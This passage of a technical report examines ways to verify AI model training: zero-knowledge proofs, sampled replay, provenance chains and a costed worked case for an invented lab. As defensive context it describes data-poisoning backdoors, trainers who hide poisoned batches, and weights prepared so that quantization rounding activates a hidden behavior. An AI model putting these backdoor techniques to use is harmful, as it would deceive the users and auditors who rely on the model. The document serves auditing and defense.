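The verifier picks $\beta$ at random, and if even one $s_i$ is missing from the table, the two sides almost certainly differ. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables of 65,536 entries in a fine-tuning system now known as VeriLoRA. One function's inputs cover too wide a range for a single table, so the system splits each input into five parts.

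A run of 500,000 steps would produce 500,000 proofs. Checking a proof is also a calculation, so the check can itself be proved. The proof for step 2 can show both that step 2 is correct and that the proof for step 1 is valid. If each later proof does the same, the verifier needs only the last one. Akgül and colleagues combine their step proofs recursively into a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. Kaizen, the system from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), extends its proof after each step, so the trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

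*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) stacks matching matrices from different layers and steps and proves all the multiplications together. This works because the prover already knows every intermediate value and doesn't have to follow the order of training. Stacking $N$ multiplications adds only about $\log N$ to the size of the proof.

These methods save the verifier much more work than they save the prover. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) note that when a system proves the entire training process, the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of steps, and they propose a different approach to avoid this.

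### The record so far

| System | Model | One step | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Eight-layer image network, 10 million weights | 64 images | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, an image network, 10.1 million weights | One batch | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | OPT-13B, a language model, 13 billion weights | One text | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
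| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (2025) | Language models fine-tuned with LoRA | 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

zkDL and Kaizen prove updates to all of a model's weights. Their times differ by a factor of about 900 for similar numbers of weights, but the researchers tested different networks, so the gap doesn't show how much faster one proof system is than the other.

VeriLoRA handles a model more than a thousand times larger, but it uses LoRA, and only on one part of each layer, with the simplest optimizer. Its proofs cover the calculations but not the choice of batch. A step takes about 13 minutes on one A100 GPU, including the commitments, which are left out of the figure of about 250 seconds that other papers usually quote. At 13 minutes per step, one pass over the 52,000 examples in the PAL\*M experiments would take about 480 days, though several GPUs could share the work. Fine-tuning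 an 8-billion-weight model on those examples with hardware reports took 4.4 hours.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks much closer to practical use. At its reported speeds, proving 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours. Its proofs also cover the choice of data and the AdamW optimizer. If every step has a proof, the trainer can't hide poisoned batches between sampled steps, so the proofs support the claim that fine-tuning used no other data.

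Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model, so they prove only the finished model's loss on texts that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. By adding up benchmarks of separate operations, they estimate that proving the loss on a 512-token text takes 41 to 59 seconds for a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, regardless of how long training took. The proof does not directly show how the weights were produced, but it could supply the losses for a statistical test without revealing the model. This would be feasible for a few hundred texts but slow for the million passages that a test of the training order may need.

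### Integers in place of floating point

The random-vector check works only if $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are exactly equal. In floating point they usually aren't, because the two calculations round at different points, so the check would reject correct answers. Most systems therefore use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. They multiply each weight by a fixed scale and round it, so 0.1234 might become 1,234. The proof then covers this integer calculation rather than the floating-point one the GPU performed.

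Small rounding differences rarely change a finished model's answers much. Over a whole training run, however, they lead to different weights, so the proof would describe a model that the trainer hasn't released.

A trainer could avoid this by using the proof's arithmetic for the training itself, but this lowers the model's quality. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. Alternatively, the trainer could prove each step from the GPU's recorded weights and ask the verifier to accept a small mismatch. But a dishonest trainer could exploit that tolerance, as with proof-of-learning.

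*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proof can work even if both parties round. The verifier accepts an answer very close to the exact, unrounded result and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance. This could eventually lead to faster checks of floating-point calculations. It doesn't solve the problem for training, because the verifier still has a tolerance and compares answers with the unrounded result, not the one the GPU produced.

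### Proving random parts of the GPU's own calculation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues (2025) that zero-knowledge proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. For a \$100 million run, that would be \$50 trillion. They say their own design would add an overhead of only 2% to 10% for the trainer.

The 500,000-fold overhead is for existing methods, which prove the whole computation. The 2% to 10% overhead covers making the run repeatable and recording commitments, so that the auditor can later demand proofs of random parts. It does not include the proofs themselves.

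This design uses a network tap to check Larkfield's own commitments. At every training step, Larkfield's GPUs would publish Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer. The auditor commits beforehand to a secret random seed that determines what the auditor checks, and reveals it only after the record is frozen.

The first proof, the genesis proof, ties Larkfield's private description of a training step to a real calculation. After Larkfield makes its commitments, the auditor picks documents at random from the dataset. Larkfield runs one full step on them from the initial weights and proves that the documents belong to the dataset and that the step followed the description. The proof doesn't establish where the initial weights came from, so they could contain the results of earlier, undeclared training. Proving their origin is a possible extension.

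To prove a step, Larkfield later replays the one that the auditor picked. It gives the numbers needed to check some random entries to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a program ran correctly. The program only has to check that the numbers match the published roots, then recalculate the chosen entries with the GPU's rounding and order of addition.

Without the random-vector shortcut, the program has to check each entry separately. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up the proof. Checking every entry would take roughly 100,000 times as many constraints as the design allows, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries per matrix. The chance of missing a change would be about $10^{-20}$ if Larkfield altered 1% of a matrix's entries, but the auditor would have only a 0.014% chance of catching a single altered entry in a 2,048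 by 16,384 matrix.

The design also enforces running claims, which are limits that Larkfield declares at the start. For compute, each step proof updates a total,

$$F_t = F_{t-1} + F_{\text{step}}, \qquad F_t \le F_{\max},$$

where $F_{\text{step}}$ is the number of operations in a step. Other claims could cover the type of training or the share of documents that a public classifier flags. Content claims matter because an auditor who never sees the data can't search it for poison.

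Limits on compute are relatively easy to check. A larger model would have weight matrices that don't fit the declared shapes, and the network device would count extra steps. If Larkfield secretly used $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks of the inputs would find some with probability

$$P = 1-\alpha^{-Q}.$$

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a trainer that doubled its data. An audit limited to compute would cost about \$15,000 to \$25,000. By the same detection formula, it would take nearly 2.9 million checks to have a 99% chance of detecting poisoning by the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the largest model of the earlier experiments.

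### Measurements, estimates and gaps

These are the estimated costs of proofs for a model the size of the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion weights:

| What the proof covers | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | \$12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | \$60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | \$360 |
| All layers, forward and backward | 7 hours | \$14,000 |

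Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of 10,000, 500, 100 and 10 of these proofs respectively, for a total of \$326,000. That is affordable for a \$100 million run but leaves most of the run unproved. Proving all layers at each of 100,000 steps would cost \$1.4 billion, even with only 4,605 entries per matrix. The design makes proofs affordable mainly by checking very little, so it doesn't refute the claim that proving a whole run is impractical.

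Even \$1.4 billion may be far too low. The seven-hour estimate assumes only 2,048 tokens. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which implies roughly 16 trillion tokens, or more than 100 million per step if the run has 100,000 steps. An auditor could check one small, randomly chosen part of each step, but the rest would go unchecked.

The researchers measured only one part of the trainer's overhead in training, the slowdown from determinism, and they used only eight GPUs. Their figure of 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing assumes an optimized program, and a simpler version adds 1.6% to 3.3%. Their estimate of the GPU time needed for proofs assumes 90 constraints per multiplication and addition, though the number could be anywhere from 50 to 150. It also assumes that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which they say may be optimistic.

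Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose trying this on a model with at least a million weights and describe it as the riskiest of their 13 open problems. If the attempt failed, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The design so far covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Some large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router decides during the run which weights process each token. The trainer would have to commit to those choices at every step and prove that the router made them correctly.

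Reinforcement learning adds a different complication because the model learns from its own answers. The trainer would need to commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers and prove that the model produced those answers. If another model scores the answers, that model needs its own training record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with math and programming tasks, where fixed rules can determine the score.

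The design also does not cover training across several data centers, because it assumes that the auditor can observe every link between machines. Different companies may control the links between sites, and the auditor would have to reconcile records from observers whose clocks disagree.

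## Linking pre-training, later training and release

The file that users download rarely comes straight from pre-training. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. Some merge the model with others, and many compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each stage changes the weights, and different companies may run different stages. A record of pre-training is evidence about the released file only if a verifier can connect the two.

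### Joining the statements

Each stage gets its own signed statement, which records the hash of the weights it loaded and the hash of the weights it produced. To link the stages, the output hash of one must equal the input hash of the next. in-toto can enforce this with its MATCH rule, which requires the files that enter one step to match the files that left an earlier one. SLSA compares the hashes in a statement's list of dependencies with the subjects of other statements.

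Sharif's lapsed draft standard adds a second link by having each statement also contain the hash of the previous one. This helps if a trainer signs two conflicting statements about the same weights, one naming a licensed dataset and the other a scraped one. The hash of the weights matches both, so only the hash of the previous statement shows which one the next statement follows.

The hash in a training log usually covers both the weights and the optimizer's state, but the next stage may load only the weights, which have a different hash on their own. Saving the weights in a different number format also changes the hash. The trainer should therefore hash the exported weights separately and issue a separate statement for each conversion.

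Matching hashes show only that the same file left one stage and entered the next, not that either stage ran properly. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks that hardware reports miss, such as swapping the weights after the program has hashed them. Its system, EVOLVE, passes memory writes that could affect the result through a monitor, which records whether anything other than the requested operation changed the output. Requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. These tests covered finished classifiers, so they don't show how much the method would slow training.

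### A chain with a missing link

Suppose Pell, the fictional company that fine-tunes Larkfield's Heron-7B, releases a chatbot with these four statements. Assume that each one is true.

| Stage | Run by | Weights in | Weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Larkfield | `07aa…` (random) | `4be1…` |
| Fine-tuning | Pell | `4be1…` | `90d2…` |
| Reinforcement learning | Pell | `e77a…` | `c358…` |
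| Compression | Pell | `c358…` | `1f06…` (released) |

The verifier works backwards from the released file to `e77a…`, which no recorded stage produced. The claims about reinforcement learning and compression still hold for the released model. The first two statements are true of `4be1…` and `90d2…`, but nothing connects those files to the release. The verifier can't conclude that the chatbot learned from Larkfield's data, let alone that it learned only from that data. The compute in the last two stages gives a minimum for the model's total training compute, but no maximum.

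As with single training steps, the claim that a model was trained on particular data needs an unbroken chain only from the stage that used the data onward, while the claim that it was trained on no other data needs one that starts at the random initial weights.

The gap may be due only to a change of file format. If `e77a…` contains the same numbers as `90d2…`, the verifier can confirm this by repeating the conversion. If the numbers differ, comparing the weights directly or testing for Larkfield's training order may still show that `e77a…` descends from Heron-7B. That would be good evidence that Larkfield's data contributed to the chatbot, but it wouldn't rule out a day of undeclared training in between.

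CoSAI expects such gaps and recommends fallbacks that still allow partial verification. In these cases, a result such as "verified back to `e77a…`" would be more useful than a pass or fail.

### Fine-tuning an unattested base model

SLSA rates each build separately, so a Level 3 fine-tune can have a Level 0 base model. This is because, if every dependency needed the same level, developers would have to start with the least risky components, at the far end of the supply chain, and couldn't make progress on their own software until those were done. Under SLSA, checking dependencies is optional, and verifiers are expected to stop at some point, since some distant component (such as the compiler that built the compiler) will always be at Level 0.

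This reasoning suits models less well because the base model is a major component. Fine-tuning Heron-7B on 52,000 examples of up to 1,000 tokens each would use at most 52 million tokens, or 0.0026% of the 2 trillion used in pre-training. The fine-tune's Level 3 rating would cover only that small part of the training. The chain of base models is also usually short, so a verifier can reasonably insist on tracing it back to the first model.

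A verifier can publish its findings in an SLSA verification summary, which may include the number of dependencies at each level. If the verifier omits this count, it is making no claim about dependencies. A summary that lists 40 dependencies at Level 3 and one at Level 0 doesn't show whether the one at Level 0 is a small Python package or the base model, so a buyer should ask about the base model specifically. Summaries also suit trainers who need to keep training details confidential, because an auditor can read the confidential statements and publish only the result.

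Even if the base model has no attestation, Pell can prove that it started from that exact file and used only the declared data in its own stage. If somebody later finds a backdoor in the base model, the model's hash will identify every attested fine-tune that started from it.

### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the trainer can fix every batch in advance. In reinforcement learning, much of the batch doesn't exist until the model has written its answers. The model may also call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and then it receives a score, or reward. If $x_t$ stands for the prompts, $a_t$ for the answers, $e_t$ for what the tools return and $r_t$ for the rewards, the batch is

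$$B_t = (x_t, a_t, e_t, r_t).$$

An auditor can recompute some of these, but the rest have to come from a record.

| Input | Can an auditor produce it again? | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, from the committed dataset | Order and random seed |
| The model's answers | Only if generation is repeatable bit for bit | Every token, the seed and the hash of the weights used |
| Results of code run in an isolated environment | Usually, with the same software | Commands, results and the hash of the software image |
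| Responses from outside services | Usually not | The full response and the time |
| Human ratings | No | The rating, the instructions and a pseudonym for the rater |
| Scores from another model | With its weights and repeatable arithmetic | The hash of its weights, its input and the score |

Developers already keep some of these records for their own purposes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log that saves each token as the model generates it, and another that saves every command and result in each isolated environment. Both logs let DeepSeek resume interrupted work, and the second also lets it trace changes and replay sessions. One cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these environments at once, so such logs are feasible at large scale. To support attestation, a trainer could add the Merkle roots of these logs to its log of training steps.

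*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, also recommends saving each attempt in full, including tool results and every component of the reward. In veRL, a training framework, the reward function often receives only the answer text and the correct solution, so it has to extract the tool results from that text. Hashing the tool results as they arrive would be safer for attestation.

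The record must include unfinished answers. If there is a 10% chance of an interruption in any minute, a one-minute answer finishes 90% of the time, but a ten-minute answer only 35%. If the trainer restarts interrupted answers from scratch, short ones are more likely to be completed, and the model learns to write shorter answers. DeepSeek avoids this bias by continuing from the saved tokens. A dishonest trainer could create a bias on purpose by discarding answers it doesn't like and blaming a crash.

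For tasks without a simple test, DeepSeek used the model it was training to score the answers, and the training also improved the model's scoring. When the scoring model changes during a run like this, the log has to include which version gave each score.

These records let an auditor replay an update, but they don't show that the inputs were genuine. Pell could invent a search result with planted text and log it as the search engine's response. Services could sign their responses and raters could sign their ratings, but ordinary web pages aren't signed this way. For these pages, the verifier has to rely on the trainer or on an outside observer of the network traffic.

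### Merging and learning from other models

Developers can merge models by averaging their weights. Such a merge is easy to attest because the statement only has to list each input model's hash and proportion, and a verifier who has the files can repeat the calculation with little compute.

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of one or more teachers. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist teachers, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and used them all to train one student. The student wrote answers and learned to match the probabilities its teachers gave to every possible next token. With eleven teachers, a full record would need at least 24 statements: one for pre-training, two for each teacher and one for the distillation. If any teacher's statement is missing, the verifier can't rule out that the student learned from unrecorded data through that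 teacher.

DeepSeek has its teachers' weights and can hash them, but a trainer that buys answers from a closed commercial model has only the text. It can commit to that text and prove that the student trained on nothing else. But if the teacher learned from pirated books or has a hidden bias, some of this may reach the student through the answers, and the trainer may have no way to know.

The teacher's provider could help by attesting the teacher's answers. PAL\*M, a hardware-based system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, can do this by signing hashes of the question, the answer, the tokenizer and the model. The student's trainer then knows which weights produced the answer without seeing them. With Llama-3.1-8B, this added about 29 seconds for one prompt and about the same for a session of 50, because most of the extra time went into hashing the model. A further statement could link the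 model's hash to the teacher's training.

Some trainers would rather not disclose the teacher model. Sharif cites a case from February 2026 in which three laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with a leading model. Such a trainer could accurately list the text as "synthetic data" but omit the most important fact about it, which is the model that produced it.

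### Compression

Quantization, a common form of compression, stores weights with fewer bits. The signature on the original doesn't cover the new file, which often comes from someone other than the trainer. CoSAI recommends a new signature after every quantization, fine-tune or distillation.

PAL\*M handles quantization the same way as fine-tuning. The signed report covers hashes of the original model, the tokenizer, the settings, the type of operation and the compressed model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the job took 813 seconds instead of 774. Chantasantitam and colleagues count no dataset as an input in this test, but the method they used, activation-aware quantization, normally runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most. A complete statement should include the hash of that text, and their format has an optional field for it.

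Sharif's format adds the hash of the quantization tool and the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so that verifiers can reject copies with unusually large errors. This might catch someone who crudely altered a layer during compression, but not an attacker who prepared the original weights so that correct rounding brings out a hidden behavior. For example, a tool that rounds to whole numbers turns 2.49 and 2.51, which are nearly equal, into 2 and 3. The hashes in such an attack would be correct and the errors would look normal, so users need safety tests of the compressed model as well as the original.

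A verifier who has the original file can also repeat the compression and compare hashes, if the tool gives repeatable results. Repeating the compression takes about 13 minutes on one GPU for a model of this size.

Compression sometimes happens before training ends. DeepSeek rounded many of the model's weights to 4 bits during later training so that the model could adapt to the lower precision. The optimizer kept 32-bit weights, but the model used the 4-bit ones to write its answers in reinforcement learning. A log of such a run has to cover both versions of the weights.

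### Knowing which data is not knowing whether it is good

A verifier can be certain that a run used a particular file without knowing whether the trainer had a right to use it, whether it contains test questions, or whether somebody planted text in it. Akgül and colleagues cite research that found ambiguous or missing license information in widely used datasets. If a trainer copies that license information into its commitment, it also copies any errors.

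Poisoned text raises the same problem. Sharif's sample statement covers 15 million documents and reports that a statistical search for outliers flagged none. That would still be true if the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents that all looked ordinary. Poisoning worked with that number of documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

It is better to put such findings in separate statements. A draft SLSA format for software dependencies records the scanner's identity, the data source, the time and the verdict for each scan for malware, licenses or known flaws. The same approach could work for datasets. Larkfield would sign a statement giving the hash of the file it used, and a specialist company would sign another about what it found in the file with that hash. If the data is confidential, the scanner could run inside an attested machine.

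Separate statements also make a verdict easier to revise. A scanner in 2028 may find planted text in a file that passed in 2026, and the training statements would then show which models had used the file.

### Choices made before the recorded run

Before a recorded run begins, the trainer collects and filters the data and tries various settings. Separate statements can cover some of this work.

| Earlier choice | What a statement can show | What it leaves open |
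|---|---|---|
| Filtering or removing duplicates with a program | This program turned this raw file into this dataset | Whether the raw file was complete and the filter sensible |
| Filtering with a trained model | The same, with the hash of the model | How somebody trained that model |
| Removing documents by hand | The files before and after | The real reasons |
| Trial runs | The data, settings and results of each declared run | Whether there were other runs |

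PAL\*M can attest preprocessing by hashing the dataset before and after. On 1% of BookCorpus, this increased the time from 236 to 379 seconds when the data stayed on disk, but added about a second when it fit in memory. A trainer has to do this only once per dataset. The system in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* keeps a record of each sample as it passes through preprocessing and training. With records like these, a trainer could show a publisher whether a filter removed an article or the model trained on it.

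Trial runs are harder to account for. *SciCheck* argues that a provenance system can't require trainers to fix the procedure in advance, because finding a good design and settings is often part of the research. If the main run reuses weights from a trial, the trial is a training stage and needs its own link in the chain. If the trainer uses trials only to choose settings, much less information passes from them to the final model. Choosing the best of 1,024 runs conveys at most 10 bits, far too little to transfer the text of a book.

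Choosing the best-scoring version of a model to release can still inflate its test score. Suppose a trainer makes 20 equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.9 points above the mean, on average. A buyer who cares about the score should ask how many versions the trainer tried, or use a new test that the trainer hasn't seen.

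## Choosing and checking the evidence for one release: a worked case

Tarnbrook, an invented lab, plans to release Plover-7B, an invented language model with 7 billion weights. The run will take 100,000 steps of 20 million tokens each, or 2 trillion tokens in total, on 512 H100 GPUs in 64 machines. Four-fifths of the text is public, and the rest comes from medical publishers whose contracts forbid Tarnbrook to disclose it. Training hasn't started, so the lab can still choose what evidence to collect.

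The run needs about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, but real training reaches only part of that speed. In Donaghy and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary PyTorch version of Open-1B reached 40.5% on one machine and 26.6% on six machines with a slow network. At 40%, Plover-7B takes 4.1 seconds per step and 114 hours in total, or about 58,300 GPU-hours.

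EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at \$2.95 per hour on 28 November, so the run would cost about \$172,000. Prices vary widely between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at \$2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of \$3.53 for mid-October, which would raise the cost to \$206,000. The cost may also fall before Tarnbrook starts, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

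### What each kind of evidence would cost

The table uses the \$172,000 figure, assumes that storage costs \$20 per terabyte per month, and leaves out staff time.

| Evidence | Added cost | Storage | Claims it supports | Whom the verifier still trusts | Basis for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | Almost nothing | Kilobytes | Tarnbrook released this file and made these claims | Tarnbrook, for everything else | Measured on a 7B model |
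| Published log with witnesses | \$6,900 | 47 GB | Tarnbrook fixed its account by certain times | Tarnbrook, for the truth of the entries; most of the witnesses | Calculated |
| Outside observer (power meters and cloud bills) | \$30,000 | 0.4 GB | Maximum compute on these machines; timing | The observer; Tarnbrook, for data, code and other machines | Assumed fee |
| Confidential computing | \$26,000 to \$55,000 | Megabytes | Data, no other data, code, settings, initial weights | Chipmakers and whoever houses the machines | Eight GPUs; **much smaller model** for data hashing |
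| Sampled replay | \$6,700, plus \$1,800 for each 1% of steps | 84 TB | Data, code and settings in the replayed steps; no large-scale cheating elsewhere | The auditor; Tarnbrook, for the other steps | 7B model, but only eight GPUs |
| Bit-exact training on any hardware | \$1.2 million to \$2.1 million, plus replay | 84 TB | The same as replay, for anyone with the data | The arithmetic library's authors; whoever replays the steps | **Much smaller model**: 1.61B on 48 GPUs |
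| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | \$86 billion | Megabytes for the final proof | Data, code, settings and compute, without revealing the data | Nobody, for the calculation itself | Estimate; **much smaller models** so far |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a compute limit | \$18,000 to \$42,000 | 84 TB | Maximum compute | Whoever controls the network taps | Estimate for an unbuilt design |

The log itself takes only 25 megabytes. Most of the storage is for document hashes. At Open-1B's average of 1,356 tokens per document, the dataset has about 1.5 billion documents, and their hashes, at 32 bytes each, take about 48 gigabytes. The \$6,900 figure is based on the machines sharing the hashing of the model's state, which then takes 0.16 seconds per step. Hashing as slow as Open-1B's, at about 6 seconds per step, would more than double the cost of the run.

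The estimate for confidential computing starts from the 13% slowdown in a benchmark of eight B200s. If 512 processes share the work, hashing the data adds about 2%, based on the time per record that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured. By a rough calculation, exchanging gradients between machines through the slow encrypted route could add as much as 17%. If the verifier also wants encrypted links between GPUs, Tarnbrook would need B200s, and the run would cost about \$404,000 at \$9.52 per GPU-hour.

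Sampled replay requires repeatable steps and a saved state every 100 steps. Making the steps repeatable slows training by 3.9% for passages of 4,096 tokens. Each state takes up 84 gigabytes, or 70 if Tarnbrook follows Open-1B in storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimizer's averages in 32. Keeping all 1,000 states costs about \$1,700 a month. After a year, storage would have cost more than making the run repeatable and replaying 3% of it, so the auditor should work soon after the run and then let Tarnbrook delete most of the states.

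Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, avoids this storage by replaying steps during the run. Its 19% overhead would cost about \$33,000 here, but the 19% comes from a 2-billion-weight model on two GPUs. The verifier would also have to trust that Tarnbrook can't break the obfuscated signing program.

Bit-exact training is slow. Open-1B's software reached only about 5% of the GPUs' rated speed, and 3% with 16-bit arithmetic. Training Plover-7B this way would take five to nine weeks instead of five days.

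### Three verifiers

A hospital software company choosing a model can't inspect Tarnbrook's cluster, but it can require evidence before it buys support. It should ask for a signed statement that includes the claim "no other data", a witnessed log, and a report from a named auditor who replayed a random 3% of the run. Together these would cost Tarnbrook about \$19,000, or 11% of the training bill, plus storage. The company can check the weights, signatures and log itself, but it has to trust the auditor for the rest.

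If Tarnbrook's main selling point is a benchmark result, Training Witnesses would be worth the higher price. It also lets a verifier who has the weights but not the training data search that data for the exact wording of particular test questions. The verifier can process the record as a stream on one processor core.

An auditor with access under contract should combine the log, the cloud provider's bills and sampled replay. Replaying 30 random intervals of 100 steps costs about \$5,400 and takes nine or ten days on one eight-GPU machine, provided the replay software follows the original order of addition. The replay exposes only 3% of the publishers' text, but that is still 12 billion tokens, so it should run on machines that Tarnbrook guards. A 3% sample would probably detect widespread cheating but miss a single false interval. Confidential computing is worth adding if a cloud provider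 houses the training machines, because it covers the steps the auditor doesn't replay.

A government that distrusts the lab should replay the whole run. This is infeasible for the largest models, but here it costs about \$179,000, which is very little for a government. It would generate the initial weights from the seed, train on the declared data with code it has read, and compare the result with the release. If every bit matches, the declared recipe produces these weights, and it no longer matters what Tarnbrook did on its own machines or whether its log is accurate. The saved states would still be useful, because different machines could replay different intervals at the same time.

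The publishers would have to agree to this, and it would probably take place in a guarded room with the state's machines. The state also has to search the data itself for planted text. If it wants to know how much computing Tarnbrook used in total, including failed trials and other models, it also needs outside observers. If it distrusts NVIDIA, it would need bit-exact training and a replay on another company's chips, each of which would take at least eight times the computing.

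### The checks in order

The early checks cost little and can end the process before anyone pays for GPUs. A failed check is a reason to ask Tarnbrook for an explanation that the verifier can test.

1. **Match the weights to the statement.** The verifier hashes every released file and looks for each hash in the signed statement. If one is missing, the statement doesn't cover that file. The download may be incomplete, or Tarnbrook may have saved the weights in another format after signing. The verifier can download the file again or repeat the conversion. If neither produces a match, the later checks would concern some other model.

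2. **Check the signatures and the log.** The verifier gets Tarnbrook's public key from a source other than the download page, checks the signature, and recomputes the chain of 100,000 entries. It then checks that each signed tree head extends the one before and has enough witness signatures. An invalid signature may only mean that Tarnbrook changed its key and the verifier has the wrong one. A missing witness signature may mean that the witness was offline. Two tree heads that contradict each other are much more serious. Restoring the log server from an old backup could cause this by accident, but the verifier should then see both versions and compare every entry that differs.

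3. **Compare the timing with the run.** Even at full rated speed, 512 H100s need 1.6 seconds for a step of this size, so a log with faster steps can't be accurate unless the run used lower-precision arithmetic. The total should be close to 114 hours, and the provider's bill close to 58,300 GPU-hours. If the provider billed 70,000, the difference would be enough for a fifth of another run.

Slower steps often have innocent causes. Open-1B's typical step time rose from 28 to 47 seconds when the team doubled the batch size late in the run, as its published schedule required. Extra billed hours can come from test jobs or from machines sitting idle during repairs, but Tarnbrook should have its own records of both.

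4. **Look for gaps at restarts.** Each restart should name a saved state whose hash already appears in the log. Steps that the cluster repeated should give the same hashes both times. The warning signs are missing steps and a starting state that matches nothing on record. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, Tarnbrook should expect only one or two, but a less experienced team may have more. Open-1B's much smaller cluster needed seven separate segments.

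A crash can destroy the last few log entries before the program writes them to disk. The verifier can test whether this explains missing entries by replaying from the last good state. Skipped updates can also be legitimate. Under its rules, the Open-1B run skipped five updates whenever the gradient became unusually large, which happened twice and affected 10 steps. Tarnbrook needs to declare any such rule before the run, or a skipped update will look like work it failed to do.

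5. **Choose the steps after the commitments are fixed.** The verifier saves the final witnessed tree head, waits for the next value from a public randomness beacon, and uses it to select 30 intervals. It should add the intervals around every restart and those in which the weights moved furthest. The check fails if Tarnbrook can't produce a state, asks for different intervals, or tries to publish a corrected log after learning the selection.

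A disk failure or an automatic cleanup may explain missing files. A single missing state is still a weak reason to skip a check, because the verifier can start from the previous one and replay another 100 steps for about \$180. A missing document is harder to replace. If Tarnbrook deleted it at a publisher's request, the log should contain a dated entry for the deletion, and the verifier should treat the affected steps as unchecked.

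6. **Replay the selected steps.** The verifier uses the same type of GPU, the same drivers and the same code, and compares hashes after each step. When they differ, it should run the step again on a second machine, then find out which part diverged first. Separate hashes for the batch, gradients, weights and optimizer state make this much easier.

If the batch is wrong, the verifier should check how the data loader restarted. Open-1B's saved state includes the text left over from the last batch, because losing it would shift every later batch. Its loader also avoids Python's built-in hash function when shuffling files, because that function can give different results each time the program starts. An honest lab could easily make either mistake. The verifier can reproduce the error and check whether the hashes then match.

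If the batch is right but the gradients differ slightly, the cause may be a different driver or a hardware error. At the rates that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, the whole run would have between 0.6 and 6 silent hardware errors. A 3% sample would have at most a 16% chance of containing at least one, and about a 1.4% chance of containing two or more. One unexplained mismatch therefore warrants a larger sample, and two are strong grounds for rejecting the claim.

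A verifier whose GPUs differ from the lab's has to accept small differences in the results, as *OVIG* does. When the limits on those differences came from other settings, *OVIG* wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest intervals on average. At that rate, an honest lab would fail a 30-interval audit 1.6% of the time, though the worst-case rejection rate was far higher. *OVIG* also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state, so the verifier needs a separate check for those.

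7. **Trace the chain back to the initial weights.** Starting from the release, the verifier follows each file to the stage that produced it until it reaches step 0. It then regenerates the initial weights from the seed. The chain is broken if a stage loaded weights that no recorded stage produced, or if the regenerated weights differ from the logged ones. An unrecorded change of format can cause the first problem. A change of hardware can cause the second, so the verifier should try again with the original hardware and software.

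The verifier also needs to check the optimizer's state at step 0. Adam's running averages normally start at zero, so nonzero values suggest that training began earlier. Tarnbrook might have copied them from a test run by mistake, but the verifier would then need that run's records too.
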